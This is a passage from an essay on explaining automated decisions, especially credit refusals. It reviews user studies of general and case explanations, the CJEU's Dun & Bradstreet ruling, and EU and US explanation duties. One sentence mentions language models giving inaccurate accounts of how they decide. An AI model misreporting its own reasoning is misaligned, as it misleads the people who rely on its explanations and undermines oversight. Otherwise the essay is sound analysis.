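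A model of a readable type may also be too big to read. Setzu and colleagues trained an ordinary decision tree on census data and got 5,452 rules with an average of more than 16 conditions each. Nobody would learn much from being sent all those rules. For images or free text, where a single pixel or word means little by itself, a scorecard is rarely a realistic substitute.

For loans, though, Rudin's argument is strong. A lender can train a scorecard and a complex model on the same records and measure how much less accurate the scorecard is. If the difference is negligible, it's hard to see why applicants should have to accept an approximate description. If it's substantial, the lender has to weigh more accurate decisions against an explanation that will be false for some applicants, and Rudin's argument doesn't resolve that tradeoff.

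### Descriptions of another system

Even a scorecard's description can become false if nobody updates it. Suppose the lender raises Rule A's threshold from 60 to 65 but leaves the old text on its website. Carla calculates a score of 60, expects a loan and is refused. She can see that something is wrong, but someone who had read only that high credit use lowers the score would not notice, because that statement is still true.

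Checking the old description against new decisions may not reveal the problem either. In one of the 2021 tests by Aïvodji and colleagues, a surrogate made for a neural network agreed with it in 95% of cases, and with three other types of model trained on the same data in 93% to 95%. A description of last year's model could therefore pass such a check against this year's, even if the new model reached its decisions differently.

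Staff may also describe the system they meant to build. The design might specify an applicant's credit use on the day she applies, while the software uses the previous month's figure. If Ana paid off her debt last week and calculated her score from the published rule, she would get the wrong answer, even though every number in the rule was correct. Mismatches can have other sources, as in an Austrian credit-scoring dispute and in language models' inaccurate accounts of how they decide.

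A lender could reduce these errors by putting a version number and date on both the description and each decision letter, so that applicants know which rule to use. An outside audit is only a partial safeguard because the company may switch models afterward. Verma, Manisha and Gujar (2026), in *Fairness Auditing*, show that auditors can limit the resulting unfairness by checking more cases, but can't rule it out with a limited number of checks.

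## What people infer from general explanations

People can misunderstand a system even after reading an accurate, up-to-date description of it. Ana might forget the points in Rule A, misjudge how much an input matters, or feel sure she has understood the rule when she hasn't. Researchers study how often this happens by giving people an explanation and then a task that requires it. Many also ask people how well they understood the explanation or how much they trust the system. Task performance and reported understanding often differ, so good results on one are weak evidence about the other.

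The standard task is forward simulation, in which people who have seen an explanation predict the system's output on new cases. For example, someone who has read Rule A could predict from Ben's and Carla's applications whether the lender would approve them. If approvals and refusals are equally common, guessing scores 50%. In a harder version, counterfactual simulation, people alter a case so that the output changes, as Ana must when she plans her next application.

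### Predicting the system's output

Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026), in *Rules or Weights?*, gave both tasks to 340 people recruited online. They had trained one small neural network to grade wines and another to tell edible mushrooms from poisonous ones, each using six facts, such as a wine's alcohol content. Each participant saw a surrogate model as a general explanation of one network. One group saw weights, which are multiplied by the facts and then added up, much as in Rule A. A second group saw rules, laid out as a small decision tree with thresholds, and a third saw a mixture. The researchers chose cases on which the surrogate agreed with the network 90% of the time. Participants made 40 predictions, some with the explanation on screen and some from memory, and learned the network's answer after each one.

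People who could see the tree predicted the mushroom network correctly 78.7% of the time and the wine network 74.8%. When they had to remember the tree, they were correct 63.9% of the time for each network. Hiding the weights made no significant difference, and for wine, people who had to remember the weights did better (72.3%) than people who had to remember the tree. But for mushrooms, people who could see the weights were correct only 65.6% of the time. Bin Rawshan and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the mushroom data contain more relationships that don't follow a straight line. The best format therefore depends on the rule and on whether people can see the explanation when they use it.

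A preliminary study in which 24 students thought aloud as they worked suggests why weights are easier to remember. Some students did rough multiplication. Others ignored the size of the numbers and remembered only whether each fact counted for or against an outcome, then checked whether its value looked high or low. These students had received something close to a full rule but used little more than the direction of each fact's effect. That may be enough for clear cases, but it is much less useful for someone near the threshold, like Ana.

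These figures cover only people who could read such explanations. Bin Rawshan and colleagues excluded another 300 people, nearly half of those they recruited, for failing a simple comprehension check. A lender can't exclude applicants who misread its letter. The experiment also had no group that learned from the network's answers alone, so it is unclear how much of people's accuracy came from the explanations.

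Changing the output was much harder than predicting it. Participants could alter only one fact about each wine or mushroom. For wine, people who had seen weights succeeded in 43.6% of attempts, compared with 26.8% for people who had seen rules. For mushrooms, the formats did not differ significantly. People struggled partly because they often repeated a change from an earlier case, whether or not it suited the new one. Using a computer model of how participants reasoned, Bin Rawshan and colleagues estimated the share of such repeats at about 43% among people who had seen rules.

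The surrogates were probably also at fault. When the researchers simulated participants' reasoning, changes that went well past the surrogate's threshold worked more often than changes that only just crossed it, which suggests that the network's thresholds differed from the surrogate's. A surrogate can therefore agree with a system in 90% of cases and still be a poor guide to changing a result. If Ana's lender published an approximation of a complex model and she cut her credit use to exactly the figure the approximation implied, she could still narrowly miss the model's actual threshold.

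### When a general explanation doesn't help

A general explanation made people no better at predicting how a network would label pictures in one experiment. In *Best of both worlds*, Schrouff, Baur and colleagues (2021) asked 78 machine learning researchers and practitioners to predict whether an image-recognition network would label each of 40 images a zebra. One group received only basic facts about the network, including its accuracy and a few sample predictions. A second group also saw a chart of how much certain concepts, such as stripes or the shape of a horse, generally contributed to the label "zebra". A third group received the facts, the chart and the scores for each individual image.

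The first group predicted the network's answer correctly 69% of the time, the second 65% and the third 82%. The drop from 69% to 65% is too uncertain to show that the general chart did harm, but nothing suggests that it helped. The chart showed that stripes matter, but not whether the network would detect enough of them on a distant animal or a zebra-donkey cross. Schrouff and colleagues acknowledge that they had picked many borderline images, which makes the test hard for a general explanation.

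The 82% is also weaker evidence of understanding than it looks. A case explanation is produced after the system has run, so it can reveal the answer. For the zebra-donkey cross, the network's answer was "not zebra" and every concept scored zero. A participant could have guessed the answer from those zeros without learning anything about how the network worked. Forward simulation is a fair test of a general explanation, but it can make a case explanation look better than it is. The experiment also can't show whether the general chart added anything to the case scores, because no group saw the scores alone. Some participants said the chart helped them decide how much weight to give each score.

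A general explanation can also consist of examples of what a system does. In *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022) studied programs that learn to play a game by trial and error, collecting rewards. They trained several players for a driving game and for Pacman, and gave each one different priorities. One driver, for instance, earned 8 points for speeding up, 5 for changing lanes and 1 for keeping to the right-hand lane. People then had to say which of two goals had higher priority for a player, or whether the two were equal.

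Some participants saw key scenes, in which the player's choice made the most difference to its expected reward, while others saw scenes picked at random. About half of each group also saw bars that broke down the player's expected reward in each scene by type, which is a case explanation of a single move. After screening, the driving game had 127 participants and Pacman had 159.

The bars improved people's answers in both games, while the key scenes helped only in Pacman. Across all the players, people who had the bars did no better with key scenes than with random ones. The key scenes seemed to add something mainly when two priorities were close together, as they were for the fast driver and for a Pacman player that put eating ghosts just ahead of eating ordinary pills:

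| What people saw | Correct about the fast driver | Correct about the ghost-eating Pacman |
|---|---|---|
| Random scenes | 18% | 12% |
| Key scenes | 26% | 30% |
| Random scenes with bars | 44% | 20% |
| Key scenes with bars | 55% | 31% |

With three possible answers, guessing would have been right about a third of the time. People who saw only random scenes did worse, perhaps because they judged a player's priorities by what it did most often. Pacman's maze contains far more ordinary pills than ghosts, so even a player that puts ghosts first will spend much of its time eating pills. An applicant who tried to work out a lender's priorities from typical decisions could make the same mistake.

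Septon and colleagues suspect the bars suited the task too well, since they showed almost exactly what people had to find out. Their participants also reasoned in the opposite direction from Ana, using explanations of single moves to work out a general priority. She has a general explanation and wants to understand a single decision.

### Understanding one's own case

In *Why and Why Not Explanations Improve the Intelligibility of Context-Aware Intelligent Systems* (2009), Brian Lim, Anind Dey and Daniel Avrahami showed more than 200 people examples of a system at work, with different kinds of explanation, and then tested them on it. A "why" explanation gave the reasons for a particular output, while a "how to" explanation described what would generally produce a given output. The "why" explanations led to better understanding and more trust than the "how to" explanations did. Newen, Bodemer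 and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty Awareness and Trust in Explainable AI*, also cite Lim and Dey's work as finding that people understood a system better when they learned why it did something than when they learned why it didn't do something else. This is a little surprising, given the argument that good explanations are contrastive.

In *Explanations as Mechanisms for Supporting Algorithmic Transparency*, Emilee Rader, Kelley Cotter and Janghee Cho (2018) tested explanations of Facebook's news feed, which is different for every user. The explanations made people more aware of how the feed worked, and helped them judge whether it was biased and whether they could control what they saw. They were less useful for judging whether the feed's output was correct. One would expect this from a general explanation, because a user who learns that the feed favours posts from close friends still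 can't tell whether it has hidden a post she would have wanted to see.

Lawyers have made the clearest complaints about using general explanations for a single decision. In *The explanation dialogues*, State, Bringas Colmenarejo and colleagues (2025) showed nine legal experts two refusals of credit by a machine learning model, one correct and one mistaken. All nine saw a general chart of each input's average contribution to the model's output. Each also saw two of three kinds of case explanation: a chart of contributions for the customer, a table of counterfactuals, and a pair of if-then rules. Acting as the bank's in-house advisers, the experts judged the explanations against EU data protection law, and six also gave interviews.

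The experts as a group preferred the case explanations, and some found that the general chart did not help them understand the decision at all. One wanted to see "factors that actually apply to the case". Another had tried to argue that the customer was creditworthy and thought the chart alone could not support that argument. A third suspected that the chart was misleading, because moving money from a savings account to a checking account would not really improve a customer's chances. A customer who moved money because of the chart would be mistaking a measure of importance for advice, which is easy to do with only a general explanation.

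The experts also had many complaints about the case explanations. One described the customer's own chart as "too difficult for me", and opinions of the if-then rules ranged from unhelpful to very helpful. A small majority thought a customer could use the counterfactuals to contest the decision, but most did not think the counterfactuals would show whether the decision was lawful and fair.

Nine experts are enough to identify problems with a chart, but far too few to show how common those problems are. No customers took part, so the experts were guessing how an average customer would read the explanations. The experts gave opinions, and nobody tested whether they could predict the model's decisions or find the mistaken refusal.

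### Liking an explanation and understanding it

*Evaluation of Human-Understandability of Global Model Explanations using Decision Tree* (Sivaprasad, Reiter and colleagues, 2023) tested plain-English explanations of decision trees that predicted heart disease, measuring both opinions and performance. The case version listed the conditions that put a particular patient at high risk. The general version listed all the tree's rules for high risk and then named the one that applied to this patient, so it included the case explanation. The analysis covered 49 people, who read both versions for easier and harder trees. They rated each explanation and marked which facts, such as smoking or cholesterol, they thought were important to the model.

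The table gives average scores from 0 to 1. A score of 1 means strong agreement in the first two rows and getting every fact wrong in the last.

| | Case, easier | General, easier | Case, harder | General, harder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand how the model would behave for another patient" | 0.71 | 0.72 | 0.67 | 0.74 |
| "This explanation helps me completely understand why" | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.63 | 0.69 |
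| Error in marking the important facts | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 | 0.30 |

The ratings for the two versions were not significantly different, but people made more than twice as many errors with the general one. Sivaprasad and colleagues sorted the 49 participants by their answers and found that 38 preferred general explanations, 16 strongly and 22 slightly, while 11 strongly preferred case explanations.

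The error scores are somewhat unfair to the general explanations, though. The correct answer after a case explanation was the handful of facts that had counted for this patient, but after a general explanation it was every fact in the tree. Someone who read the general version and marked only the facts that had decided this patient's result would have understood the case but scored badly. Some errors also came from the wording. Many people confused similar measures of cholesterol, and roughly half or more left out a fact when it was introduced with "even if" because it pointed away from the patient's high-risk result.

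The first row of the table shows that people felt almost as sure about how the model would treat another patient after reading one patient's explanation as after reading all the rules for high risk. A case explanation can't justify that confidence, because the next patient may fall under a different rule. Readers may generalise this way even when designers follow Microsoft's advice not to encourage it.

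Septon and colleagues also found that people identified a player's priorities better with the reward bars than with videos of the key scenes, but were no more confident or satisfied. A company that chose between explanations by asking users which they liked could easily miss this kind of improvement.

The evidence on recommendations is too limited to settle much. *Exploring The Role of Local and Global Explanations in Recommender Systems* (Radensky, Downey and colleagues, 2021) reports two studies, each with 30 computer scientists, of a service that recommends research papers. The general explanation listed the terms that counted most in a user's feed, and the case explanation gave two to four terms behind a single recommendation. In the first study, people who had both explanations felt better able to explain how the service should improve than people who had only one. Nine of the 30 said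 they forgot about the case explanations or rarely used them, while one mentioned not using the general explanation. Radensky and colleagues think the screen layout may have been partly responsible.

None of the first study's main results remained significant after the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons. In the second study, people had to spot irrelevant recommendations and predict which relevant paper the service would wrongly rank last. The kind of explanation made no significant difference to their accuracy. On one of the two topics, people given both kinds of explanation took longer than people given only the general one, but a follow-up study did not confirm this. Radensky and colleagues describe the studies as small-scale, and they could easily have missed a real difference. The kind of explanation may also have mattered little, since computer scientists can usually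 tell from a title and abstract whether a paper interests them.

### Trust after a disappointing result

A short general explanation can preserve people's trust when a decision goes against them. In *How Much Information?* (2016), René Kizilcec studied an online course in which students graded one another's work and an algorithm adjusted the grades for differences between graders. One group of students saw only their final grade, a second also read a description of the grading procedure, and a third received that description along with their peers' original grades and the adjustments. Students who got a lower grade than they expected trusted the system less in the first and third groups, but not in the second.

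The extra figures added detail, but they were also about the student's own case, whereas the description was general. A disappointed student who reads that the procedure corrects for strict graders has some reason to accept the result, while one who sees that a classmate gave her a higher grade has something specific to dispute. The experiment can't separate the effect of more detail from the effect of detail about one's own case, so it doesn't show that a moderate amount of information is best. If trust fell because the figures were about the student's own case, that isn't necessarily a failure, because people need specific facts to find mistakes.

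Whether more trust is good depends on the system. Newen and colleagues call the aim trust calibration, a balance between how much people trust a system and how trustworthy it is. To test for it, researchers have to show people a better system and a worse one and check whether they trust the better one more. Kizilcec's students all dealt with the same grading procedure, so their answers can't show whether the description made their trust more accurate or just greater. It may only have made it greater, since in the bail experiment with law students, a misleading general explanation could lead people to trust a model they would otherwise reject.

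### Noticing unfairness

Dodge, Liao and colleagues (2019), in *Explaining Models*, tested whether explanations help people notice unfair predictions. They recruited 160 online workers and used the COMPAS records to train a model that predicted whether a defendant would reoffend. In one version of the model, being African American raised the predicted risk. For the other version, they had first processed the data to reduce this bias. Each participant judged six defendants and rated, from 1 to 7, how far they agreed that the software had made the prediction fairly. Two of the six were borderline defendants for whom a change of race could tip the original model's prediction. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation:

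| Explanation | Kind | What it told people |
|---|---|---|
| Influence | General | How strongly each fact raised or lowered the predicted risk, in plus and minus signs |
| Demographic | General | For each fact, the share of past defendants with the outcome that the model predicted |
| Sensitivity | Case | Which changes to this defendant's details would have altered the prediction |
| Similar cases | Case | How many past defendants with the same details had the predicted outcome |

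People gave lower ratings to the biased version of the model, and the drop was much clearer for predictions that could change with the defendant's race. Ratings of these predictions differed more from ratings of the rest when people saw case explanations than when they saw general ones. The difference was largest with sensitivity explanations, which are counterfactuals. In these, people could read that a defendant would have received a different prediction if he had been white. Someone who saw only plus and minus signs would have had to infer that the defendant was close enough to the threshold for his race to change the prediction.

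The evidence for this advantage is suggestive but not strong. The overall difference between the four kinds of explanation fell just short of statistical significance, although sensitivity explanations did significantly better than influence explanations when Dodge and colleagues compared them directly. The results also give no clear support for the opposite advantage, that general explanations are best at exposing a bias that runs through the whole model. People rated the biased version as less fair on average across all four kinds.

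Fairness ratings depended heavily on what participants already believed. About a third of them considered it fair to use race or were neutral, and they did not rate the biased version lower than the processed one. They saw only an ordinary fact about the model in a sentence that most people would read as evidence of discrimination. General explanations also raised fairness ratings mostly among people who already trusted machine learning. If a lender's customers said in a survey that its general explanation was fair, their answers would partly reflect their earlier opinion of such systems.

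### Why the results conflict

Such disagreements are typical of the field. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) found that general explanations improved people's understanding and kept them from trusting a model too much in some studies, but added work without improving results in others. They suggest that the difference depends largely on the type of data. Someone making a prediction from a table of figures can't easily see how the figures lead to it, so it helps to know what each one contributes. People can examine a text or picture directly, so they need the general explanation less.

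This fits several of the results. The decision trees helped people who were working from tables of facts about wine and mushrooms, while the general chart didn't help people looking at pictures of zebras. Computer scientists could judge a recommended paper by reading its abstract. But Ziadeh and Knoche base the idea on only a few studies, and the legal experts don't fit it, because some of them found the general chart useless even though they were working from a table of credit data.

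The level of disclosure may explain more. The wine and mushroom explanations were close to full rules that people could use to work out an answer. The zebra chart and the credit chart only showed how much each concept or input generally mattered, so the experts could not have learned from the credit chart why the bank had refused this customer. Experiments that compare "general" with "case" explanations without varying the level of disclosure may therefore be measuring how much people were told as well as which kind of explanation they got.

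The participants also differ. According to Ziadeh and Knoche, experts rely less on case explanations because they can often judge a case from the raw data, and they are more interested in how the model works overall. Online workers have a financial reason to finish quickly. Of the 41 papers in the survey, only 12 tested a system on the experts it was meant for. Only one study reported how complex its task was, so it is hard to tell whether studies with conflicting results used equally difficult tasks.

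Ana knows less about credit than a bank's analyst, but she has much more at stake than someone paid a few pounds to classify mushrooms, and she might read a letter about her own loan several times. In the heart disease study, about four fifths of the participants were 30 or younger, and the patients they read about were at least 60. Kizilcec's students come closest to her situation because they had received real grades for their own work, but that experiment measured their trust in the grading, not whether they understood how they got their grades.

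## What the law asks for

The law limits a lender's choice of which kind of explanation to give. If software alone refused Ana's loan, the GDPR would entitle her to "meaningful information about the logic involved". Lawyers argued for years over whether this phrase covered the individual decision or only the system in general, and the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) addressed the question in 2025.

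Three articles of the GDPR require organisations to provide "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions. Under Articles 13 and 14, an organisation has to provide this information when it collects someone's data, or soon after it gets the data from elsewhere. Under Article 15, people can ask for it, including after a decision. The duty applies at least to the decisions described in Article 22, which software makes without human involvement and which have legal or similarly serious effects. Article 22 permits these decisions only if they are necessary for a contract, a law authorises them, or the person has explicitly agreed. If the decision relies on a contract or consent, the person can ask for a member of staff to step in, and can also give their own view and contest the decision.

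None of these articles mentions an explanation of an individual decision. Recital 71, in the preamble, does, but a recital isn't binding by itself, which is partly why Wachter, Mittelstadt and Floridi could argue in 2017 that there was no right to such an explanation. Mostowy (2020), in *Explaining Opaque AI Decisions, Legally*, agreed that Articles 13 to 15 call for information about the system as a whole, but derived a right to an explanation of the individual decision from the right to contest it under Article 22.

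### The ten-euro phone contract

The CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns a customer whom the judgment calls CK. A mobile phone operator in Austria refused her a contract for 10 euros a month because her finances weren't good enough according to an automated assessment by the credit-scoring company Dun & Bradstreet Austria.

CK complained to the Austrian data protection authority, which ordered the company to explain the logic. The company challenged the order, arguing that because of trade secrecy it didn't have to say more than it already had. It had told CK a score and said that certain socio-demographic data about her had been "given equal weighting" in calculating it. In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court held that this didn't enable her to understand how the company had arrived at the score.

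Suppose a company scores people by taking the plain average of three ratings from 0 to 100, for age, sex and address. Someone with ratings of 90, 80 and 85 scores 85, and someone with ratings of 20, 30 and 10 scores 20. The company could truthfully tell both of them that it had weighted their data equally. That general explanation leaves out how the company turns an address into a rating, which is probably what a person with a low score would want to know.

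The score the company had shown CK indicated very good credit standing, yet the operator had refused her over 10 euros a month. The explanation therefore failed to account for the refusal and seemed to describe a different result.

The 2019 decision was final, but the company gave CK no further information after it. The City Council of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing the decision, still found that the company had already met its obligation. CK went to court again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the company had to disclose. The expert listed the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, the value CK had received for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also wanted a list of scores that the company had calculated with the same rule in the six months before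 and after CK's, so that she could check the information.

CK would have received the full rule, the materials for an inference trace, and other people's results to test them against. The Vienna court asked the CJEU whether the GDPR required this much disclosure. The CJEU answered on 27 February 2025, more than five years after CK won her first case.

### The procedure and principles "actually applied"

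The CJEU began with the wording, which varies between the EU's official languages. The Dutch and Portuguese versions require useful information, the Romanian relevant information, and the Spanish and Polish important information. The English "meaningful" can mean that the information is easy to understand or that it is valuable. The judges treated these meanings as complementary. They found "logic" equally broad, and noted that the Czech and Polish versions use words that translate as "procedure" and "principles", which became the core of the ruling.

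The judges then reasoned that the main purpose of the information is to let people use their rights under Article 22 to give their view and contest the decision. People can't do this properly unless they understand the reasons for the decision.

Paragraph 57 draws on Recital 71 to conclude that Article 15 gives people a right to an explanation of "the functioning of the mechanism involved" in the decision and also "of the result of that decision". The right therefore covers both kinds of explanation. Paragraph 58 words the duty slightly differently. The organisation must explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles "actually applied" to use the person's data to obtain a specific result, such as a credit profile.

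Under Paragraph 59, a company can't meet this duty just by handing over a complex mathematical formula or by describing every step of the automated process in detail, because neither would be concise and intelligible enough. In the terms used for Ana's loan, neither a complicated full rule nor an exhaustive inference trace is enough by itself. The objection is to complexity and length, so it probably doesn't apply to Rule A or to the sum 40 + 0 − 15 + 25.

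A company also cannot refuse to explain its system on the grounds that it is too complex. Under paragraph 61, the person must be able to understand which of her data the system used. The CJEU's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds that she should also understand how the system used them, but a press release is not binding.

The judges' most practical suggestion, in paragraph 62, is that the Vienna court could find it sufficient, for a credit profile like CK's, to tell her how far a change in her data "would have led to a different result". This is close to a counterfactual explanation, but the judges did not require every company to provide it.

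One counterfactual would probably not be enough under the rest of the judgment. If the lender told Ana only that she would have got the loan without the missed payment, she wouldn't learn that it had also used her income and credit use, as paragraph 61 requires. A safer letter would read something like this:

"We used your payment history (one missed payment), the share of your credit limit in use (30%) and your yearly income (50,000 euros). You scored 50 and needed 60. You would have scored 75 with no missed payment, or 60 with 10% of your limit in use. A higher income alone would not have been enough, because we count income only up to 60,000 euros."

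Most of this letter is about Ana, but the last sentence also tells her something about the rule for everyone.

### The score CK saw

Paragraphs 63 to 65 deal with CK's remaining complaints. The question of whether the data about her were correct falls under a different part of Article 15, which gives her the right to a copy of the data. That right also covers the credit profile the company sent to the phone operator, because data that a company generates about someone also count as that person's data.

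Explaining why the two results differed is a separate task. If the Vienna court established that the actual profile differed from the one CK had seen, the company would have to explain the procedure and principles behind the actual profile. Even an accurate description of the "equal weighting" calculation would not meet that requirement.

The words "actually applied" exclude descriptions of the wrong system, such as an outdated scorecard left on a lender's website. The judgment doesn't address whether they also exclude surrogate models. A decision tree that agrees with a neural network in 95% of cases is concise and intelligible, but the network didn't apply it. If courts read the words strictly, a company with a complex model may have to rely on results from the model itself, such as counterfactuals checked by running the altered data through it. Under a looser reading, an approximation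 might be acceptable even for the applicants it gets wrong.

### Trade secrets

Austrian law had generally excluded access where it would compromise a trade secret, but the CJEU held that the GDPR doesn't allow such a rule. A company that believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data must submit that information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see, though the person should still learn something.

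This arrangement would also cover the expert's list of other people's scores. A judge could use the list to check whether the company had described its method correctly, without necessarily showing it to CK. The compromise is sensible, but it depends on someone taking the dispute to an authority or a court, and few people would do that over a phone contract as CK did.

Langenbucher and Bauer, in *Explaining Credit Scores*, are less satisfied with the ruling because it leaves no room for experts to audit a formula on a customer's behalf. Such an expert could learn a great deal from a formula that means nothing to the customer. Like Barocas and colleagues, Langenbucher and Bauer worry about who chooses the counterfactuals. Only the scoring company can run the model, so an outsider could hardly tell whether the company had picked the counterfactuals that made its decisions look best. They suggest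 that a neutral body, probably a public one, should inspect the model and produce standardised explanations.

The first objection is slightly overstated. The judges held that a formula isn't a sufficient explanation, but that doesn't stop a court from asking for the formula when it checks an explanation. Radtke, in *Right to explanation*, expects national courts to consider limited disclosure of an algorithm when someone needs it to assess the company's explanation, for instance in proceedings where the judge sees the algorithm but the other party doesn't. The second objection is harder to answer because most explanations will never reach a judge.

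### How much the ruling settles

Radtke concludes that the ruling ends the argument for now and that the GDPR includes a right to an explanation of specific decisions. This seems right as a reading of paragraph 57. A company could still point out that the formal answer, in paragraph 66, mentions only the procedure and principles, not an explanation of the result. But the procedure and principles in question are those applied to "the personal data concerning that person", and people have to understand the reasons for a decision before they can contest it. The person in Germany who asked SCHUFA about a score and reported receiving only "a general explanation" would have a strong argument that this was too little, provided the score counted as an automated decision.

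It often will. In 2023, in an earlier case about SCHUFA, the same court held that calculating a credit score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. Without that ruling, a scoring company could have said that the phone company made the decision, and the phone company could have said that it didn't know how the score worked.

Some lawyers had argued that the "logic involved" must be as general in Article 15 as in Articles 13 and 14, because all three use the same wording and Articles 13 and 14 apply before any decision. Radtke answers that a request under Article 15 would then be pointless, since it would only return what the person had already received, and cites an earlier CJEU ruling that Article 15 requires more specific information than the other two. On this reading, people get a general explanation before a decision and can ask for a specific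 one afterwards.

The judges' test is whether the information lets a person understand and contest the decision. They did not choose between general and case explanations as researchers define them. A lender that sent Ana the whole of Rule A in plain words, with the data it held on her, might well pass this test, because she could work out how the rule led to her decision. Selbst and Powles made a similar argument from the word "meaningful". But few systems are as simple as Rule A, and for more complex ones a company will normally have to say something about the individual case.

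National courts still have to decide how many counterfactuals are enough, how much detail an ordinary person can understand, and how to weigh each claim of secrecy. They may also have to decide who explains the cutoff score. Langenbucher and Bauer point out that CK faced two automated decisions, the score and the operator's refusal, which probably followed from a minimum score the operator had set. The refusal wasn't part of the case. Even if Dun & Bradstreet explained her score perfectly, she still wouldn't know what score she had needed.

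### Proposed changes to the GDPR

The text the judges interpreted was still in force in December 2026, but the EU is negotiating changes to it. The European Commission proposed them in November 2025 in its Digital Omnibus package. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal no longer framed Article 22 as a prohibition with limited exceptions. In its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026), EDRi welcomed an early compromise among the member states that appeared to drop this change.

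The member states agreed on their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Talks on a final text can begin only when the European Parliament also has a position, which should happen in February, according to Rudl's *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026).

A change to the rules on access requests could matter as much as a change to Article 22. The Commission proposed letting organisations refuse requests that abuse the right of access by pursuing aims other than data protection. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) notes that Uber drivers have used access requests to defend their rights as workers. The article covers a European Trade Union Institute study, which concludes that the package would weaken the data protection rights of all workers in the EU. An applicant who wanted an explanation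 to help them get a loan might face a similar objection, although the GDPR itself gives people a right to contest automated decisions.

### Rules that require other explanations

Other laws divide the two kinds of explanation differently. None of the ones below requires a company to publish its full rule.

| Law | General explanation | Case explanation | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
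| GDPR, Articles 13 to 15 | Procedure and principles | Result for this person | In force, with changes under negotiation |
| US Regulation B | None | Specific main reasons for a refusal | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 27 | Main parameters of a recommender system | None | In force |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 17 | None | Reasons for each moderation decision | In force |
| EU AI Act, Article 86 | Role of the AI system | Main elements of the decision | Probably no practical effect before December 2027 |
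| California's rules on automated decisions | Notice before use | Access on request afterwards | Businesses must comply from 1 January 2027 |

### Specific reasons in US credit law

Regulation B, which implements the US law against discrimination in lending, requires only a case explanation. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant a statement of the specific, principal reasons, or tell her that she can request one. The regulation expressly rules out two general answers: that the refusal followed from the lender's internal standards or policies, and that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score. A US lender therefore couldn't simply tell Ana that its scorecard had given her too few points.

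Under the official commentary on the regulation, a lender that uses a scoring system may name only factors that the system actually scored, and it can't leave out one that was a principal reason for the decision. It has to name the true factor, such as the age of a car, even if the applicant wouldn't see what that has to do with repaying a loan. According to the commentary, giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant.

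But the reasons can be very short. A lender doesn't have to describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it can write "length of residence" without adding that the residence was too short. Ana's letter could consist of "payment history" and "proportion of credit limit in use". That would help her look for an error in her file, but she would learn less about how to qualify than from a good general explanation, because the letter wouldn't include the points, the threshold or a change that would have been enough.

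In circulars from 2022 and 2023, the CFPB said that lenders using complex algorithms must still give specific and accurate reasons, and can't just tick the nearest item on a sample form. In May 2025, the agency withdrew 67 guidance documents. Withdrawing guidance can make enforcement less likely, but the duty to give specific reasons comes from the regulation, which the withdrawal didn't change.

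### Recommendations and moderation on platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, applies both kinds of duty, each to different activities. Under Article 27, online platforms that recommend content must describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. They must include the most important criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. This roughly matches the third level of disclosure, which covers direction and ranking, though the article doesn't explicitly require direction.

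Under Article 27, these parameters should explain why the platform suggests certain information to a user. A user who wonders about one video gets the same explanation as everyone else. The viewer who asked about the documentary may not get even that, because the article covers platforms that publish what their users upload, such as YouTube, and not an ordinary subscription service that licenses its films. It also exempts most small companies.

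Article 17 applies when a platform restricts something a user has posted because it considers the content illegal or against its terms. The platform might remove a video, show it to fewer people, stop payments for it or suspend the account. It must then give the user a clear and specific statement of reasons, including the facts it relied on, the law or term it thinks the user broke, and why. It must also state whether it used automated means, but it doesn't have to explain how they work.

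The difference in treatment makes sense, because a moderation decision accuses someone of breaking a rule and she may want to appeal, while a platform can't sensibly write to a user about each of the thousands of videos it didn't recommend. But moderation and recommendation can be hard to tell apart from outside. A video's maker might lose the same number of viewers whether the platform pushes it down the rankings as a penalty or the recommender system ranks it low because it predicts that few people will watch it. She is entitled to reasons for the penalty, but for the low prediction she can only read the system's general parameters.

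### Article 86 of the AI Act

Under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, a person affected by a decision has the right to ask the organisation that used an AI system to explain clearly what part the system played and what the decision's main elements were (Mishcon de Reya, *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making*). The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also be based on a system from the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes assessing people's creditworthiness, according to the leasing industry group Leaseurope.

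Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the right. Radtke thinks the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling leaves it little to add beyond the role of the AI system, because the two laws cover nearly the same decisions. But Article 22 of the GDPR concerns decisions software makes alone, while Article 86 covers decisions an organisation makes "on the basis of the output" of an AI system. If a bank employee looked at Ana's score, considered her file and then refused her, the GDPR right might not apply but the AI Act right could. She would then need to know the system's role, because the employee might have followed the score or overruled it. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, wants the explanations to let people challenge decisions effectively, which is close to the test in the GDPR ruling.

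It is hard to work out when people can use the right. The AI Act, including Article 86, became generally applicable on 2 August 2026. An amending regulation, which Abreu Advogados' *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI* (2026) identifies as Regulation 2026/1744, had come into force on 27 July. The adopted text (Council of the EU, 2026) doesn't change Article 86, but it postpones the rules that classify listed systems, including those for credit, as high-risk until 2 December 2027.

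The amended Act also exempts high-risk systems already in use by that date, unless their designs change significantly afterwards. Together, these provisions seem to leave Article 86 in force but with no credit system to apply to yet. Even after December 2027, a lender that kept its old model might owe no explanation under the AI Act, and a scorecard as simple as Rule A might not count as an AI system. However, systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by August 2030, even if their designs don't change.

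### Notice and access in California

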